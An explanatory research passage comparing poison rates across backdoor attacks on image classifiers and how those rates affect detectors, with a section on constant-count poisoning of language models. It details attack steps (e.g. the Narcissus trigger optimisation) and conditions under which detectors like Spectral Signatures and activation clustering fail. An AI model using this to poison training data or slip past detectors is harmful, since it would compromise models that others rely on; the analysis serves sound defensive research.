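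Image size affects the strength of a warp. Abad and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 128 pixels on each side to suit their networks. This spreads each edge over about four times as many pixels, so the gradient in the formula above falls to about a quarter. If the attacker warps the enlarged image, the change in brightness also falls to about a quarter, unless the shift grows with the image. The same would apply to ImageNet pictures, which are seven times as wide as those in CIFAR-10. Two experiments that both use "WaNet with default settings" may therefore have triggers of different strength.

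Attack success also depends on the network. In the patch experiments, VGG-19 was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. Abad and colleagues attribute VGG-19's vulnerability to its greater capacity, since larger networks can learn patterns that occur in only a small part of the data. They are less sure about AlexNet, but suggest that its dropout layers, which randomly switch off neurons during training, may interfere with learning the trigger.

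#### The cutoff

The minimum effective poison rate also depends on the ASR an attack must reach to count as effective. For ISSBA, the highest ASRs in the 2023 study were 50% at a poison rate of 0.5% and 90% at 2%. With a cutoff of 50%, the minimum rate is 0.5% or lower. With a cutoff of 80%, it is above 0.5% and at most 2%, and with a cutoff of 95%, it is above 2%.

Papers also use the same name for different attacks. WaNet is usually a dirty-label attack, but *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) lists it as clean-label. Minimum poison rates for the two versions are not comparable.

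### A high ASR may not last

All of these rates are for models that nobody has tried to repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that a high ASR is not enough for an attacker, because the owner may briefly retrain the model on a small set of trusted images. A backdoor is easy to remove this way if the poison rate is too low, and easy to detect if it is too high. They tested their own repair method on six attacks, including their version of WaNet. It removed the backdoors using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, and reduced test accuracy by no more than 2%.

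Faint triggers seem especially easy to remove. Abad and colleagues took WaNet and ISSBA models from the 2023 study, mostly with a poison rate of 2%, and retrained them for a tenth of the original number of passes. This brought the ASR down to around 10%, about what a clean CIFAR-10 model would score. They were testing fine-pruning, a defence that normally starts by removing neurons, but retraining worked even without that step.

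Qi and colleagues also applied fine-pruning to their CIFAR-10 models. The ASR fell from 93.9% to 1.9% for WaNet and from 100% to 0.1% for ISSBA. It stayed at 100% for the corner patch, which had only 150 poison images, compared with 2,500 for WaNet and 1,000 for ISSBA. The extra poison in the WaNet and ISSBA attacks evidently did not make their backdoors more durable than the patch. Fine-pruning was a poor defence overall in these tests, since it reduced clean accuracy to about 83%. However, Abad and colleagues used it to remove a patch backdoor without much loss of accuracy.

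An attacker who expects the owner to fine-tune the model could therefore need a higher poison rate than the sweeps suggest. For some triggers, no rate might be enough, if adding more poison doesn't make the backdoor survive fine-tuning.

### Does the share or the number of poison samples decide?

An attacker who needs 1,000 poison images in a dataset of 50,000 may need the same number in a dataset of a million, or may need the same percentage, which would be 20,000 images. Applying one percentage to every dataset in an evaluation assumes that the number needed grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

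There are reasons to expect either. Suppose a training set of N samples contains n poison samples, and training makes E passes over it in batches of size B. Then:

poison samples per batch = B × n/N

poison samples seen during the whole training = E × n

Adding clean data lowers the share of poison samples but leaves their count unchanged. If the clean data are unrelated to the trigger, the model should have as many chances to learn it as before, just spaced further apart, so the count should matter most. If the clean data counteract the backdoor, there are more clean samples counteracting each poison sample as the dataset grows, so the share should matter more.

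A distinctive patch is close to the first case, because clean images almost never contain it. WaNet is probably closer to the second, because its poison images look very much like clean ones and its cover samples train the model not to respond to warps in general. A minimum number of poison images might therefore hold across datasets of different sizes for patches but not for warps.

The image experiments don't settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poison images or on their share of the training data. At a 10% rate, Hou and colleagues used 5,000 poison images on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on the ImageNet subset. WaNet's ASR was 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on the ImageNet subset, so doubling the number of poison images did not raise it. But both values are close to 100%, and the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes. Qi and colleagues' blended-picture attack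 had almost the same ASR with 150 poison images on CIFAR-10 (93.5%) as with 13,000 on ImageNet (93.7%). They did not look for the minimum on ImageNet, so far fewer might have been enough there too. A proper test would use one dataset, keep the same poison images, and change only the amount of clean data.

Lukas and Kerschbaum write that an attacker can backdoor CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, by poisoning 400 of its 400 million training pairs, a poison rate of 0.0001%. This supports the view that the count of poisoned samples matters, but it is weaker evidence than their own results because they cite it from other work and did not test it.

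#### Language models

The best evidence for the count comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They followed the usual rule for efficient training and gave larger models more text, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poison documents into each training set. Each poison document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase.

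The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. Those 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Their share was more than 20 times higher for the smallest model, yet the attack was about equally effective. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task.

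If this holds more widely, a fixed percentage is a poor way to set the amount of poison in tests on language models. Poisoning 1% of the tokens would use about 6,000 times as much poison as was needed for the largest model in the experiment. A fixed percentage would also suggest that attackers must plant more documents in larger training sets, when the number they need hardly changes.

The result has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple, easily recognised behaviour. Backdoors that make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training might need more poisoned examples, and the number needed might not stay constant. It is also unclear how well a backdoor planted at this stage would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

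The experiment does not show that WaNet has a constant minimum count either. Its trigger, a rare phrase, is more like a patch than a warp, since it is the same in each poison document and almost never appears in clean ones. To find out whether faint triggers behave the same way, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a trigger that varies from sample to sample and resembles ordinary data.

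## How can clean-label attacks be compared when only the target class can be poisoned?

A clean-label attacker alters only samples that already belong to the target class, so the size of that class limits the poison rate. The limit is 10% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and far lower on datasets with many classes. Some papers report the rate as a share of the target class and others as a share of the whole training set, so "10%" on CIFAR-10 can mean 500 images or 5,000.

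### The ceiling

Let N be the number of training samples, N_t the number in the target class and n the number of poison samples. A clean-label attacker who alters existing samples cannot alter more than N_t of them, so

poison rate = n/N ≤ N_t/N

With C classes of equal size, the poison rate can be at most 1/C. The last column of the table shows how much of the target class the attacker must alter to reach a poison rate of 0.1%.

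| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Ceiling | Share of the class at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 10% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 0.5% | 20% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,300 | 0.1% | 100% |

The two most common poison rates in the literature, 1% and 5%, are therefore impossible for a clean-label attack on Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet.

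An attacker who adds new samples has no such limit. If she added 5,000 patched photographs of birds to CIFAR-10, the poison rate would be 5,000/55,000, or 9.1%, and all 5,000 clean bird images would remain. But she would need thousands of new bird photographs, and benchmarks normally alter images already in the dataset.

When the poison rate reaches its ceiling, every bird in the training set carries the trigger. The model can then classify them all by the trigger alone, and it may fail on birds without it at test time. Qi and colleagues call this case trivial and expect a severe loss of clean accuracy, so they test CL and SIG only at poison rates up to 5%.

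A fully poisoned class is also trivial for a detector, which only has to find the class and discard it to reach a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero. It does not have to separate poison images from clean ones within a class.

Damage to the target class can begin well before the whole class is poisoned. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, tested clean-label versions of several attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that poisoning more of the class raised the ASR but lowered the model's accuracy on clean images of that class. They recommend reporting this accuracy separately, because a victim who compared the classes could notice the drop. Overall accuracy can hide the drop, especially when there are many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, a model that misclassified every clean image of one class would lose at most half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

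### Ten percent of what?

On CIFAR-10, 10% of the target class is 500 images, or 1% of the dataset. A reader who mistakes the percentage of the class for a percentage of the dataset will overestimate the amount of poison tenfold, or 200-fold on a dataset with 200 classes.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) calculates the poison rate as a fraction of the whole dataset for dirty-label attacks and of the target class for clean-label ones. At a clean-label rate of 0.1, SIG had an ASR of 48.18% and CL only 1.78%. The researchers therefore raised the rate to 0.5 for these two attacks and left both out of the tests at 0.01.

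The tests cover rates from 0.01 to 0.5. For CIFAR-10, they correspond to the following numbers of images:

| Stated rate | Poison images, dirty-label | Poison images, clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 50 (CL and SIG not run) |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 2,500 |

At every stated rate, the dirty-label attacks use ten times as many poisoned images as the clean-label attacks. If a defence stops SIG more easily than the corner patch at a stated rate of 0.5, the difference could come from the trigger, the labels or the corner patch's 22,500 extra poisoned images.

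Converting the rates to a common unit also makes studies comparable. The next table does this for SIG on CIFAR-10. It includes results from *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024), which gives its rates as shares of the target class. The figures from that paper are for randomly chosen images.

| Study | Rate as stated | Poison images | Share of dataset | Share of class | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
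| Nguyen and colleagues | 5% | 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 50.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 10% | 500 | 1% | 10% | 60.5% |
| *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts* | 0.1 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 48.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 20% | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 78.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | 2% | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 80.2% |
| *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts* | 0.5 | 2,500 | 5% | 50% | 70.5% |

The stated rates of 20% and 2% describe the same amount of poison, and the two ASRs, both measured on a ResNet18, are within two percentage points of each other. The 2026 experiment had a lower ASR with two and a half times as much poison, so ASR does not depend only on the amount of poison. That experiment used a different network, WRN-16-1, but the ASR was no higher (64.8%) when the researchers repeated the attack on a ResNet18.

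The results for CL disagree even when converted to the same units. Qi and colleagues had an ASR of 99.8% with 150 images, whereas the 2026 experiments had 1.78% with 500. Both groups say they followed the published attack code. The network is one possible cause. Without a defence, CL had an ASR of 95.4% on WRN-16-1 and 94.7% on ResNet18 in the 2026 experiments, but 45.9% on PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet18. The strength of the distortion or the trigger could also have differed. A poison rate therefore does not fully describe a CL attack, even when its denominator is clear.

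### Why does a correct label make the trigger harder to learn?

A classifier usually learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one sample is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the label's logit is p − 1, and its size shows how strongly the sample pushes the model to change.

Suppose the model already recognises most birds and trucks. It may give a patched bird a probability of 0.99 of being a bird, so the push is only 0.01. It may give a patched truck labelled "bird" a probability of 0.01 of being a bird, so the push is 0.99. At this stage of training, the truck pushes the model about 99 times as hard to learn a feature that predicts "bird", and the patch is the easiest such feature to learn.

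The contrast is smaller at the start of training, when the model cannot yet recognise anything. At that stage it may learn the patch along with wings and beaks, which is probably one reason clean-label attacks can work. But the patch helps with fewer images than wings and beaks do, because only some of the 5,000 bird images carry it.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this in terms of hard samples: the less an image looks like the rest of its class, the more the model has to rely on the trigger to fit the label.

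The size of the effect is clearest when only the labelling changes. Zeng and colleagues made clean-label versions of the patch and blended-picture attacks by putting the same triggers on images of the target class. They compared these with the usual dirty-label versions, with CL and with their own attack, Narcissus. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and PubFig, a set of 12,454 face photographs of 83 public figures. The table shows the ASR on images from other classes, averaged over three runs.

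| Attack | CIFAR-10, 25 poison images (0.05%) | PubFig, 3 poison images (0.024%) | Tiny ImageNet, 50 poison images (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, dirty-label | 88.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Patch, clean-label | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Blended picture, dirty-label | 78.0% | 30.2% | 0.5% |
| Blended picture, clean-label | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| CL | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Narcissus | 97.4% | 99.9% | 85.8% |

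On CIFAR-10, keeping the correct labels reduced the ASR by 86 percentage points for the patch and 77 for the blended picture. The Tiny ImageNet results provide little evidence about the effect of the labels, because both versions of both attacks failed.

A clean-label patch can still work with more poison. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it had an ASR of 30.8% when 250 random target-class images were poisoned, 45.0% with 500 and 78.3% with 1,000. The dirty-label patch in the table had a higher ASR with 25 images than the clean-label patch had with 1,000. If the two setups were similar enough to compare, keeping the correct label meant the patch needed at least 40 times as many images. Zeng and colleagues describe such simple attacks as ineffective unless the attacker poisons an extreme share of the class, such as 70% on CIFAR-10, which would be 3,500 images, or 7% of the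 dataset.

### How CL, SIG and Narcissus get around the problem

CL makes the ordinary features less useful. In its more effective version, the attacker slightly changes each image to make a model misclassify it (an adversarial perturbation), then adds the trigger. If the perturbation lowers the probability the model gives to "bird" for a bird image from 0.99 to 0.3, the image's push on the model rises from 0.01 to 0.7. To calculate the perturbation, the attacker needs a model that can tell the classes apart, and Zeng and colleagues point out that training one takes data from all classes. Another version uses a generative network to mix features of other classes into the image.

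SIG leaves the bird as it is and adds a faint wave of light and dark stripes over the whole picture. This is simpler because the attacker needs no model and no data from other classes. But the model can still learn the bird's intact features instead of the stripes, and SIG needs many poisoned images, about 1,000 for an ASR of 80% in the better results above. On CIFAR-10, it did not reach 80% in the 2026 experiments on any of three networks, even with half of the class poisoned. It did better on other datasets, with an ASR of 90.9% on CIFAR-100 (ResNet18) and 100% on GTSRB (WRN-16-1).

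Narcissus changes the trigger itself. CL and SIG use triggers that have nothing to do with the target class, so the model has to learn the connection from scratch. Narcissus calculates a pattern that already looks typical of the class to a neural network:

δ* = the allowed pattern δ that minimises the sum of L(f(x + δ), t) over the attacker's images x of the target class

Here t is the target class, f is a surrogate model that the attacker trains herself, and L is the loss for classifying x + δ as t. The attack has four steps:

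1. The attacker trains the surrogate on public images of other things, then briefly on her images of the target class.
2. She starts with an empty pattern and changes it step by step to lower the loss. After each step, she clips it so that no pixel value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 255.
3. She adds the finished pattern to a few images of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
4. At test time, she adds the pattern at three times its original strength to any image that she wants the model to misclassify.

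The method needs no training data from other classes. It also needs far fewer poison images than the other two, reaching an ASR of 97.4% on CIFAR-10 with 25 images, which is 0.5% of the target class.

Part of that success could come from strengthening the trigger at test time. A pattern with features that networks associate with birds might make even an unpoisoned model classify an image as a bird. Applying the same strengthened trigger to a clean model would test this. Zeng and colleagues list an ASR of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, and if that figure is for the Narcissus trigger, most of the success comes from the poison. Strengthening the trigger also makes the minimum poison rate depend on how visible a trigger the attacker is willing to use at test time. The same is true of CL, whose trigger in these experiments was faint in the training images but could use the full range of pixel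 values in the test images.

Narcissus still worked well on CIFAR-10 in the 2026 experiments, with an ASR of 99.4% on ResNet18 and 95.5% on PreAct-ResNet18. But its ASR was only 51.0% on the GTSRB traffic signs with WRN-16-1, so its very low minimum poison rates may not hold for every dataset and network.

### Which images the attacker chooses

Even with the same trigger, some images of the target class are more useful to the attacker than others. An unusual bird, such as one that looks a bit like an airplane, is hard for the model to recognise, so the model is more likely to rely on the trigger.

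Nguyen and colleagues look for such images without access to the other classes. They run the target class's images through a network that someone else has trained, then score each image by the average distance between its features and those of its nearest neighbours in the class. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores.

For both the patch and SIG on CIFAR-10, 250 images chosen in this way gave an ASR of more than 80%, while 1,000 random images did not. With a cutoff of 80%, selection therefore reduced the minimum rate to less than a quarter of the rate needed with random images. Selection also helped the blended picture, but its ASR stayed below 70% even with 1,000 selected images.

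Most evaluations choose the poison images at random, so an attacker who chose them carefully could use less poison than the reported minimum rates. This matters especially for clean-label attacks, since a dirty-label attacker's images are all hard to fit to their new label.

### When classes have different sizes

When classes differ in size, the maximum poison rate of a clean-label attack depends on the target class. CovType, a table of 581,012 plots of forest land with seven types of tree cover, is an extreme case. Lodgepole pine makes up about 49% of the rows and cottonwood/willow about 0.5%, so an attacker could poison no more than those shares of the dataset. At a poison rate of 0.4% (about 2,300 rows), the attacker would alter less than 1% of the target class if it were lodgepole pine, but about 85% if it were cottonwood/willow.

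Image datasets can have the same problem. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* lists nine of the 43 classes in GTSRB that each make up less than 0.8% of the training data. None of them could be the target of SIG at a poison rate of 2%, the rate Qi and colleagues used on this dataset. Even a rate of 0.3%, or about 118 images, would poison more than 37% of such a class, compared with 13% of an average-sized class.

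The choice of target can also affect how easily the model learns the trigger. One of the nine rare classes had an accuracy of only 43% in a model trained on clean data. The model evidently had trouble learning the ordinary features of these signs, so a trigger might face less competition from them than in a class that the model recognises perfectly. The class's small size keeps its maximum poison rate low, but the minimum rate needed for a successful attack might also be low. An evaluation that reports only "GTSRB, 0.3%" leaves out both effects.

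Averaging over several target classes does not fully solve the problem if the poison rate is the same for each. That rate would poison most of a small class but only a small part of a large one. At higher rates, the smallest classes might have too few examples and have to be left out, in which case the averages at different rates would cover different targets.

### Choosing a common axis

The share of the whole dataset that is poisoned is the most practical axis for plotting clean-label and dirty-label attacks on one graph. It is defined the same way for both, and within a single dataset it is proportional to the number of images the attacker has to poison. The curves for clean-label attacks end earlier because only the target class can be poisoned, and marking that ceiling on the graph makes this clear.

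Poison rates measured over the whole training set can mislead when compared across datasets, because the same rate can mean different numbers of poison images and different shares of the target class. Zeng and colleagues used a poison rate of 0.05% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. That was 0.5% of the target class on CIFAR-10 but 10% on Tiny ImageNet, because the classes there are much smaller. Narcissus had a lower ASR on Tiny ImageNet, even with twice as many poison images and 20 times the class share.

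The share of the target class better describes the task of a detector that examines one class at a time. It also shows how close a clean-label attack is to its maximum. Its weakness is that the same share takes more poison in a dirty-label attack than in a clean-label one. A clean-label attack with class share s poisons s × N_t of the N_t images originally in the class. A dirty-label attack adds images to the class, so it needs 1/(1 − s) times as many, or s × N_t/(1 − s). On CIFAR-10, a 20% share takes 1,000 clean-label or 1,250 dirty-label images, and a 50% share takes 2,500 or 5,000.

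Comparing attacks by the number of poison images is best for questions about the attacker's effort, because the count does not depend on the size of the dataset. For an attacker who contributes a few pictures of herself to a face-recognition dataset, this is the relevant number, and she may not know how large the dataset is. But the count does not show how much clean data accompanies the poison.

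An evaluation could also give each attack whatever rate it needs to reach the same ASR, say 80%. This avoids comparing a working attack with a failed one, and it fairly shows how much more poison a clean-label attack needs. On CIFAR-10, the dirty-label blended-picture attack came close to 80% with 25 images, while SIG needed about 1,000. The detection tasks are then very different, however, because poison makes up 0.5% of the target class for the blended attack and 20% for SIG. A difference in TPR could come from the amount of poison alone. The comparison would also exclude some attacks, because they may not reach the chosen ASR at any rate below the ceiling.

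No single axis covers all of these questions, but readers can calculate the poison's share of both the target class and the dataset if an evaluation gives the number of poison images and the sizes of the class and dataset. The ASR has to be measured at each rate, on the same network and with the same choice of images. The most useful pairs of attacks for comparing detectors have nearly equal class shares and counts, and both attacks work. On CIFAR-10, SIG with 1,000 images and a dirty-label patch with 1,250 would be such a pair, with poison making up 20% of the target class in both.

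## Why does the poison rate change what a detector can see?

Detectors look for different signs of poison, and the poison rate affects each sign differently. Methods that search a class for a separate group of samples depend on the poison's share of that class, and they can fail when the share is tiny or when it reaches half. Methods that test a model's response to one sample at a time mostly need the model to have learned the backdoor. Methods that compare training losses need the model to learn the backdoor early. Some newer detectors raise the poison rate by setting aside samples that look clean and training again on the rest.

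### A second group inside a class

A ResNet18 turns each image into 512 numbers, called features, which its last layer uses to pick a class. It may classify both patched trucks and real birds as "bird", but for different reasons, so their features usually differ. Tran, Li and Mądry (*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 2018) argue that the poison stands out in these features even when it doesn't stand out in the raw pixels. The trigger alone predicts the label very well, so training strengthens the features that respond to it.

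How clearly the poison stands out depends on its share of the class, e, and on the distance d between the average features of the poison and the clean images. Draw a line through the two averages and measure each image's position along it. Say the clean images have an average position of 0 and a variance of σ², and the poison images have an average of d and the same variance. The average of the whole class is then ed, and the variance of the class along this line is

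σ² + (1 − e)(ed)² + e((1 − e)d)² = σ² + e(1 − e)d²

The poison adds the term e(1 − e)d². The table gives its size for a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 that takes its images from other classes. The last column matters for the Spectral Signatures detector, described below.

| Poison rate | Share of class (e) | Variance added by the poison | Shift d at which this equals σ² | Difference in average score |
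|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.010 d² | 10.1σ | 0.98 d² |
| 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.028 d² | 5.9σ | 0.94 d² |
| 1% | 9.1% | 0.083 d² | 3.5σ | 0.82 d² |
| 5% | 33.3% | 0.222 d² | 2.1σ | 0.33 d² |
| 10% | 50% | 0.250 d² | 2.0σ | 0 |

The added variance grows more than eightfold between poison rates of 0.1% and 1%, but by only an eighth between 5% and 10%. The table keeps d constant, but d probably also shrinks at low rates, because a network that has barely learned the trigger has no strong features for it. Qi and colleagues plotted the features of the target class for the blended-picture attack and found the poison harder to see at 0.1% than at 1%.

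### Spectral Signatures

Spectral Signatures scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along the direction in which the class's features vary most. If the poison adds enough variance, that direction runs from the clean images to the poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues define when this works. Clean and poison samples are "ε-spectrally separable", where ε is the poison's share and is below one half, if there is a cut-off distance such that

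- fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie beyond it, and
- fewer than a fraction ε of the poison samples lie within it.

The definition becomes less strict as the poison rate rises. At a rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, it allows fewer than 50 of the 5,000 clean bird images beyond the cut-off and practically no poison images within it. At 1%, it allows about 450 clean images beyond the cut-off and 45 poison images within it.

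Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its average, gives a shift that is always large enough. If the direction of greatest variance runs exactly along the shift, a cut-off halfway between the two groups meets both conditions whenever

d² > 4σ² / (e(1 − 2e)²)

The required shift is about 20σ at a poison rate of 0.1%, 8σ at 1% and 10σ at 5%. These are worst-case figures, and features with a bell-shaped distribution would separate at smaller shifts. More poison does not always make detection easier, because at a share of one half the formula's denominator is zero and no shift is large enough.

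Clean images average a score of σ² + e²d² and poison images average σ² + (1 − e)²d², so the difference is (1 − 2e)d². At a 10% rate, the poison adds more variance than at any other rate in the table, but the class average lies exactly midway between the two groups, so their average scores are equal and the ranking can't separate them. At higher rates, the clean images would have the higher average score.

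A moderate share doesn't guarantee detection either, because d may be small. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) presents an attack that lets the attacker choose any target class at test time. The paper tested Spectral Signatures on a mix of 5,000 clean and 500 poison samples, the same proportions as in the 1% row of the table, and found no clear separation.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an even worse result. The attacker alters images of the target class so that they still look normal but have features like those of patched images from another class. The researchers hid 100 such images among about 800 and told the detector which class to search. The detector was set to flag 135 images, but it found no poison for most of the class pairs tested. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15. The researchers attribute the failure to the small separation between the poison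 and the target class.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, found a similar overlap in a traffic-sign network. They trained a linear classifier on features labeled as poison or clean, information a detector doesn't have, and it separated the two with an accuracy of only 68% to 77% on three pairs of signs.

### What whitening adds

Real features vary more in some directions than in others. Images of birds, for example, differ a lot in pose and background, and these differences can hide a group of poison images.

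Suppose the natural standard deviation is 5 in the direction of greatest variation and 1 along the shift, and d is 6. At a poison rate of 1%, the poison raises the variance along the shift from 1 to about 4. The variance in the other direction is 25, so Spectral Signatures picks that direction and misses the poison.

SPECTRE, a detector from 2021, first whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that the clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance of 25 falls to 1 while the variance along the shift stays at 4, making the shift the direction of highest variance. SPECTRE then gives each sample a "quantum entropy" (QUE) score, which can use several high-variance directions instead of only the top one.

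The defender doesn't know which images are clean. If she measured the variances on the whole class, including the poison, whitening would also shrink the variance from 4 to 1. Every direction would then have the same variance, and the detector would in effect pick one at random. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a minority of unusual samples cannot distort much.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which applies SPECTRE to models trained across many devices, shows mathematically that both parts are necessary. Without whitening, an attacker can place the poison near the middle of the clean samples along the direction the detector uses. The detector then removes clean samples from the edges, which raises the poison's share. This may also be what happened to the hidden-trigger images, where Spectral Signatures did worse than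 chance.

Whitening cannot compensate for a very low poison rate. In the example, a rate of 0.1% would give a variance of only 1.35 along the shift. With 512 features and about 5,000 images, random variation alone can push the largest measured variance to about 1.7, so the poison would hardly stand out. A robust estimate also needs most of the samples to be clean, so SPECTRE has the same trouble as Spectral Signatures when half the samples are poisoned.

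Whitening also cannot create a shift that isn't there. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on its own attack against distilled datasets, which are small synthetic replacements for large training sets. SPECTRE failed to separate the poison on CIFAR-10 even when it searched only the target class, and the paper concluded that SPECTRE was not a reliable defence against the attack.

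### Clustering, and the problem at one half

Activation clustering splits a class into two groups. It first reduces the features to a few components, then applies k-means, which searches for the split with the least variation within the groups.

If we ignore the first step, splitting the poison from the clean images removes e(1 − e)d² of the variance, the same quantity as before. But k-means could also cut the clean images in half along some natural feature. If that feature is normally distributed with variance λ, this removes about 0.64λ. Splitting off the poison removes more only if d is greater than about 4.7√λ at a poison rate of 0.3%, or 2.8√λ at 1%. Activation clustering found none of the Trojan, CL or Dynamic poison in Qi and colleagues' tests at 0.3%, possibly because it split the birds by pose or background instead.

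Once the detector has two groups, it has to decide which one is poison. The usual rule is to take the smaller group, which assumes that poison is the minority. Qi and colleagues removed any group with less than 35% of the class. On CIFAR-10, dirty-label poison makes up more than 35% of the target class when the poison rate is above about 5.4%, and clean-label poison does when the rate is above 3.5%. Above these rates, a detector with this cutoff would leave the poison in place even if it had separated the groups perfectly.

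The WaNet results fit this well. At a poison rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, poison makes up 33.3% of the target class, just under the limit, and activation clustering found nearly all of it. On GTSRB, activation clustering found none of the poison at the same rate. That rate gives 1,960 poison images, and the largest class has only about 2,250 images, so the poison would make up at least 47% of whichever class the attacker chose.

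When a dataset has many classes, a detector that deletes the smaller group can help the attacker. At a 1% poison rate on ImageNet, poison can fill most of the target class. The clean images would then be the smaller group, so the detector would delete them and keep the poison.

SCAn, another detector from 2021, uses statistics instead of group size to decide whether a class is infected. It compares two descriptions of the features: one bell-shaped distribution, or two with the same spread but different averages. For a class of n images, the improvement in fit from using two (measured as twice the gain in log-likelihood) is

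n × e(1 − e)d²/σ²

if the method assigns every image to the right group. The factor n × e(1 − e) is about 50 at a rate of 0.1%, 455 at 1% and 2,500 at 10%, so this test has no trouble noticing two equal groups. The detector must still work out which group is clean, and a few trusted images can help. SCAn uses trusted clean data, and it found 93.1% of the WaNet poison on GTSRB that activation clustering missed.

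### The same poison spread over every class

All the shares so far are for an all-to-one attack, where every poison image gets the same label. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images of each class and labels them as the next class, so airplanes are labeled as cars, cars as birds, and so on.

In an all-to-all attack at a 1% rate on CIFAR-10, each class loses 50 images to the next class and gains 50 poison images from the previous one. Poison then makes up 1% of every class, compared with 9.1% of one class in an all-to-one attack, and adds about an eighth as much variance for the same d. For detectors that search one class at a time, an all-to-all attack at 1% is therefore about as hard to detect as an all-to-one attack at 0.1%. The advantage for these detectors is that poison doesn't reach half of each class until the overall rate is 50%.

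Detectors that search only the most suspicious classes can also miss poison in the other classes. Qi and colleagues let SPECTRE remove images only from the half of the classes with the highest scores. If the poison were spread evenly across all classes, half of it would be where SPECTRE couldn't remove it.

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, propose a detector that does not use the share of poison within each class. It gathers unusually high or low activations from every hidden layer, then leaves out some of the last layers, where features mostly reflect the class, to keep clean images of different classes together. It divides the whole dataset into two groups and treats the more stable one as poison, meaning the one that stays together over a wider range of densities. They reason that poisoned images form a compact group because they share the trigger. The share that matters for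 this method is the overall poison rate, which is the same for all-to-one and all-to-all attacks. Since group size does not decide which group is poison, the method should also be less sensitive to a class with more poison than clean images.

### Testing how the model behaves

STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC need no comparison with the rest of the class. Each changes something and checks whether the prediction for one sample survives:

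- STRIP measures the entropy of the predictions after disturbing the image, for example by laying other images over it. The entropy is low if a strong trigger keeps producing the same class.
- SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same.
- IBD-PSC leaves the image alone and changes the model. It multiplies the parameters of the normalisation layers by a factor such as 1.5, starting near the output, and measures how confident the model remains in its original answer.

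Hou and colleagues developed IBD-PSC partly because pixel values cannot exceed 255. Multiplying pixel values can hide a white trigger patch by turning the area around it white, and it hardly changes a clean image that is already black and white.

These methods depend on the model having learned the backdoor. In the IBD-PSC experiments with a clean model, confidence fell at almost the same speed for images with and without the trigger. In three models trained at a poison rate of 10%, it fell for clean images but hardly changed for triggered ones. Hou and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, enlarging the features enough makes a backdoored model assign every input to the target class. The model already assigns triggered images to that class, so their prediction doesn't change. Predictions for clean images of the target class might stay the same for the same reason, which could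 cause false alarms when someone uses the method to scan a training set.

The poison rate matters because it determines whether the model learns the trigger. If the model has only memorised the poison images, laying another picture on top would change its prediction for a patched truck as much as for any clean image. The result for one image does not depend directly on how many others carry the trigger, so there is no special threshold at half of a class.

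Once the model has learned the backdoor, more poison may not help a detector much. In Qi and colleagues' tests at a poison rate of 0.3%, STRIP found all of the corner-patch poison but only 14.0% of the blended-picture poison. At 5%, it found only 4.3% of the poison from WaNet, which warps images. STRIP was set to flag about 10% of clean images, so it flagged warped images less often than clean ones. The model had learned the warp, but the warp probably did not survive STRIP's changes to the image. The attack in *Marksman Backdoor* also evaded STRIP, with similar entropy for clean and triggered images.

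### Which samples does the model learn first?

A patch is usually easier to learn than the shape of a bird, so the loss on poison images may fall sooner. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) uses this to isolate them. Its early training replaces the ordinary loss ℓ of each sample with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

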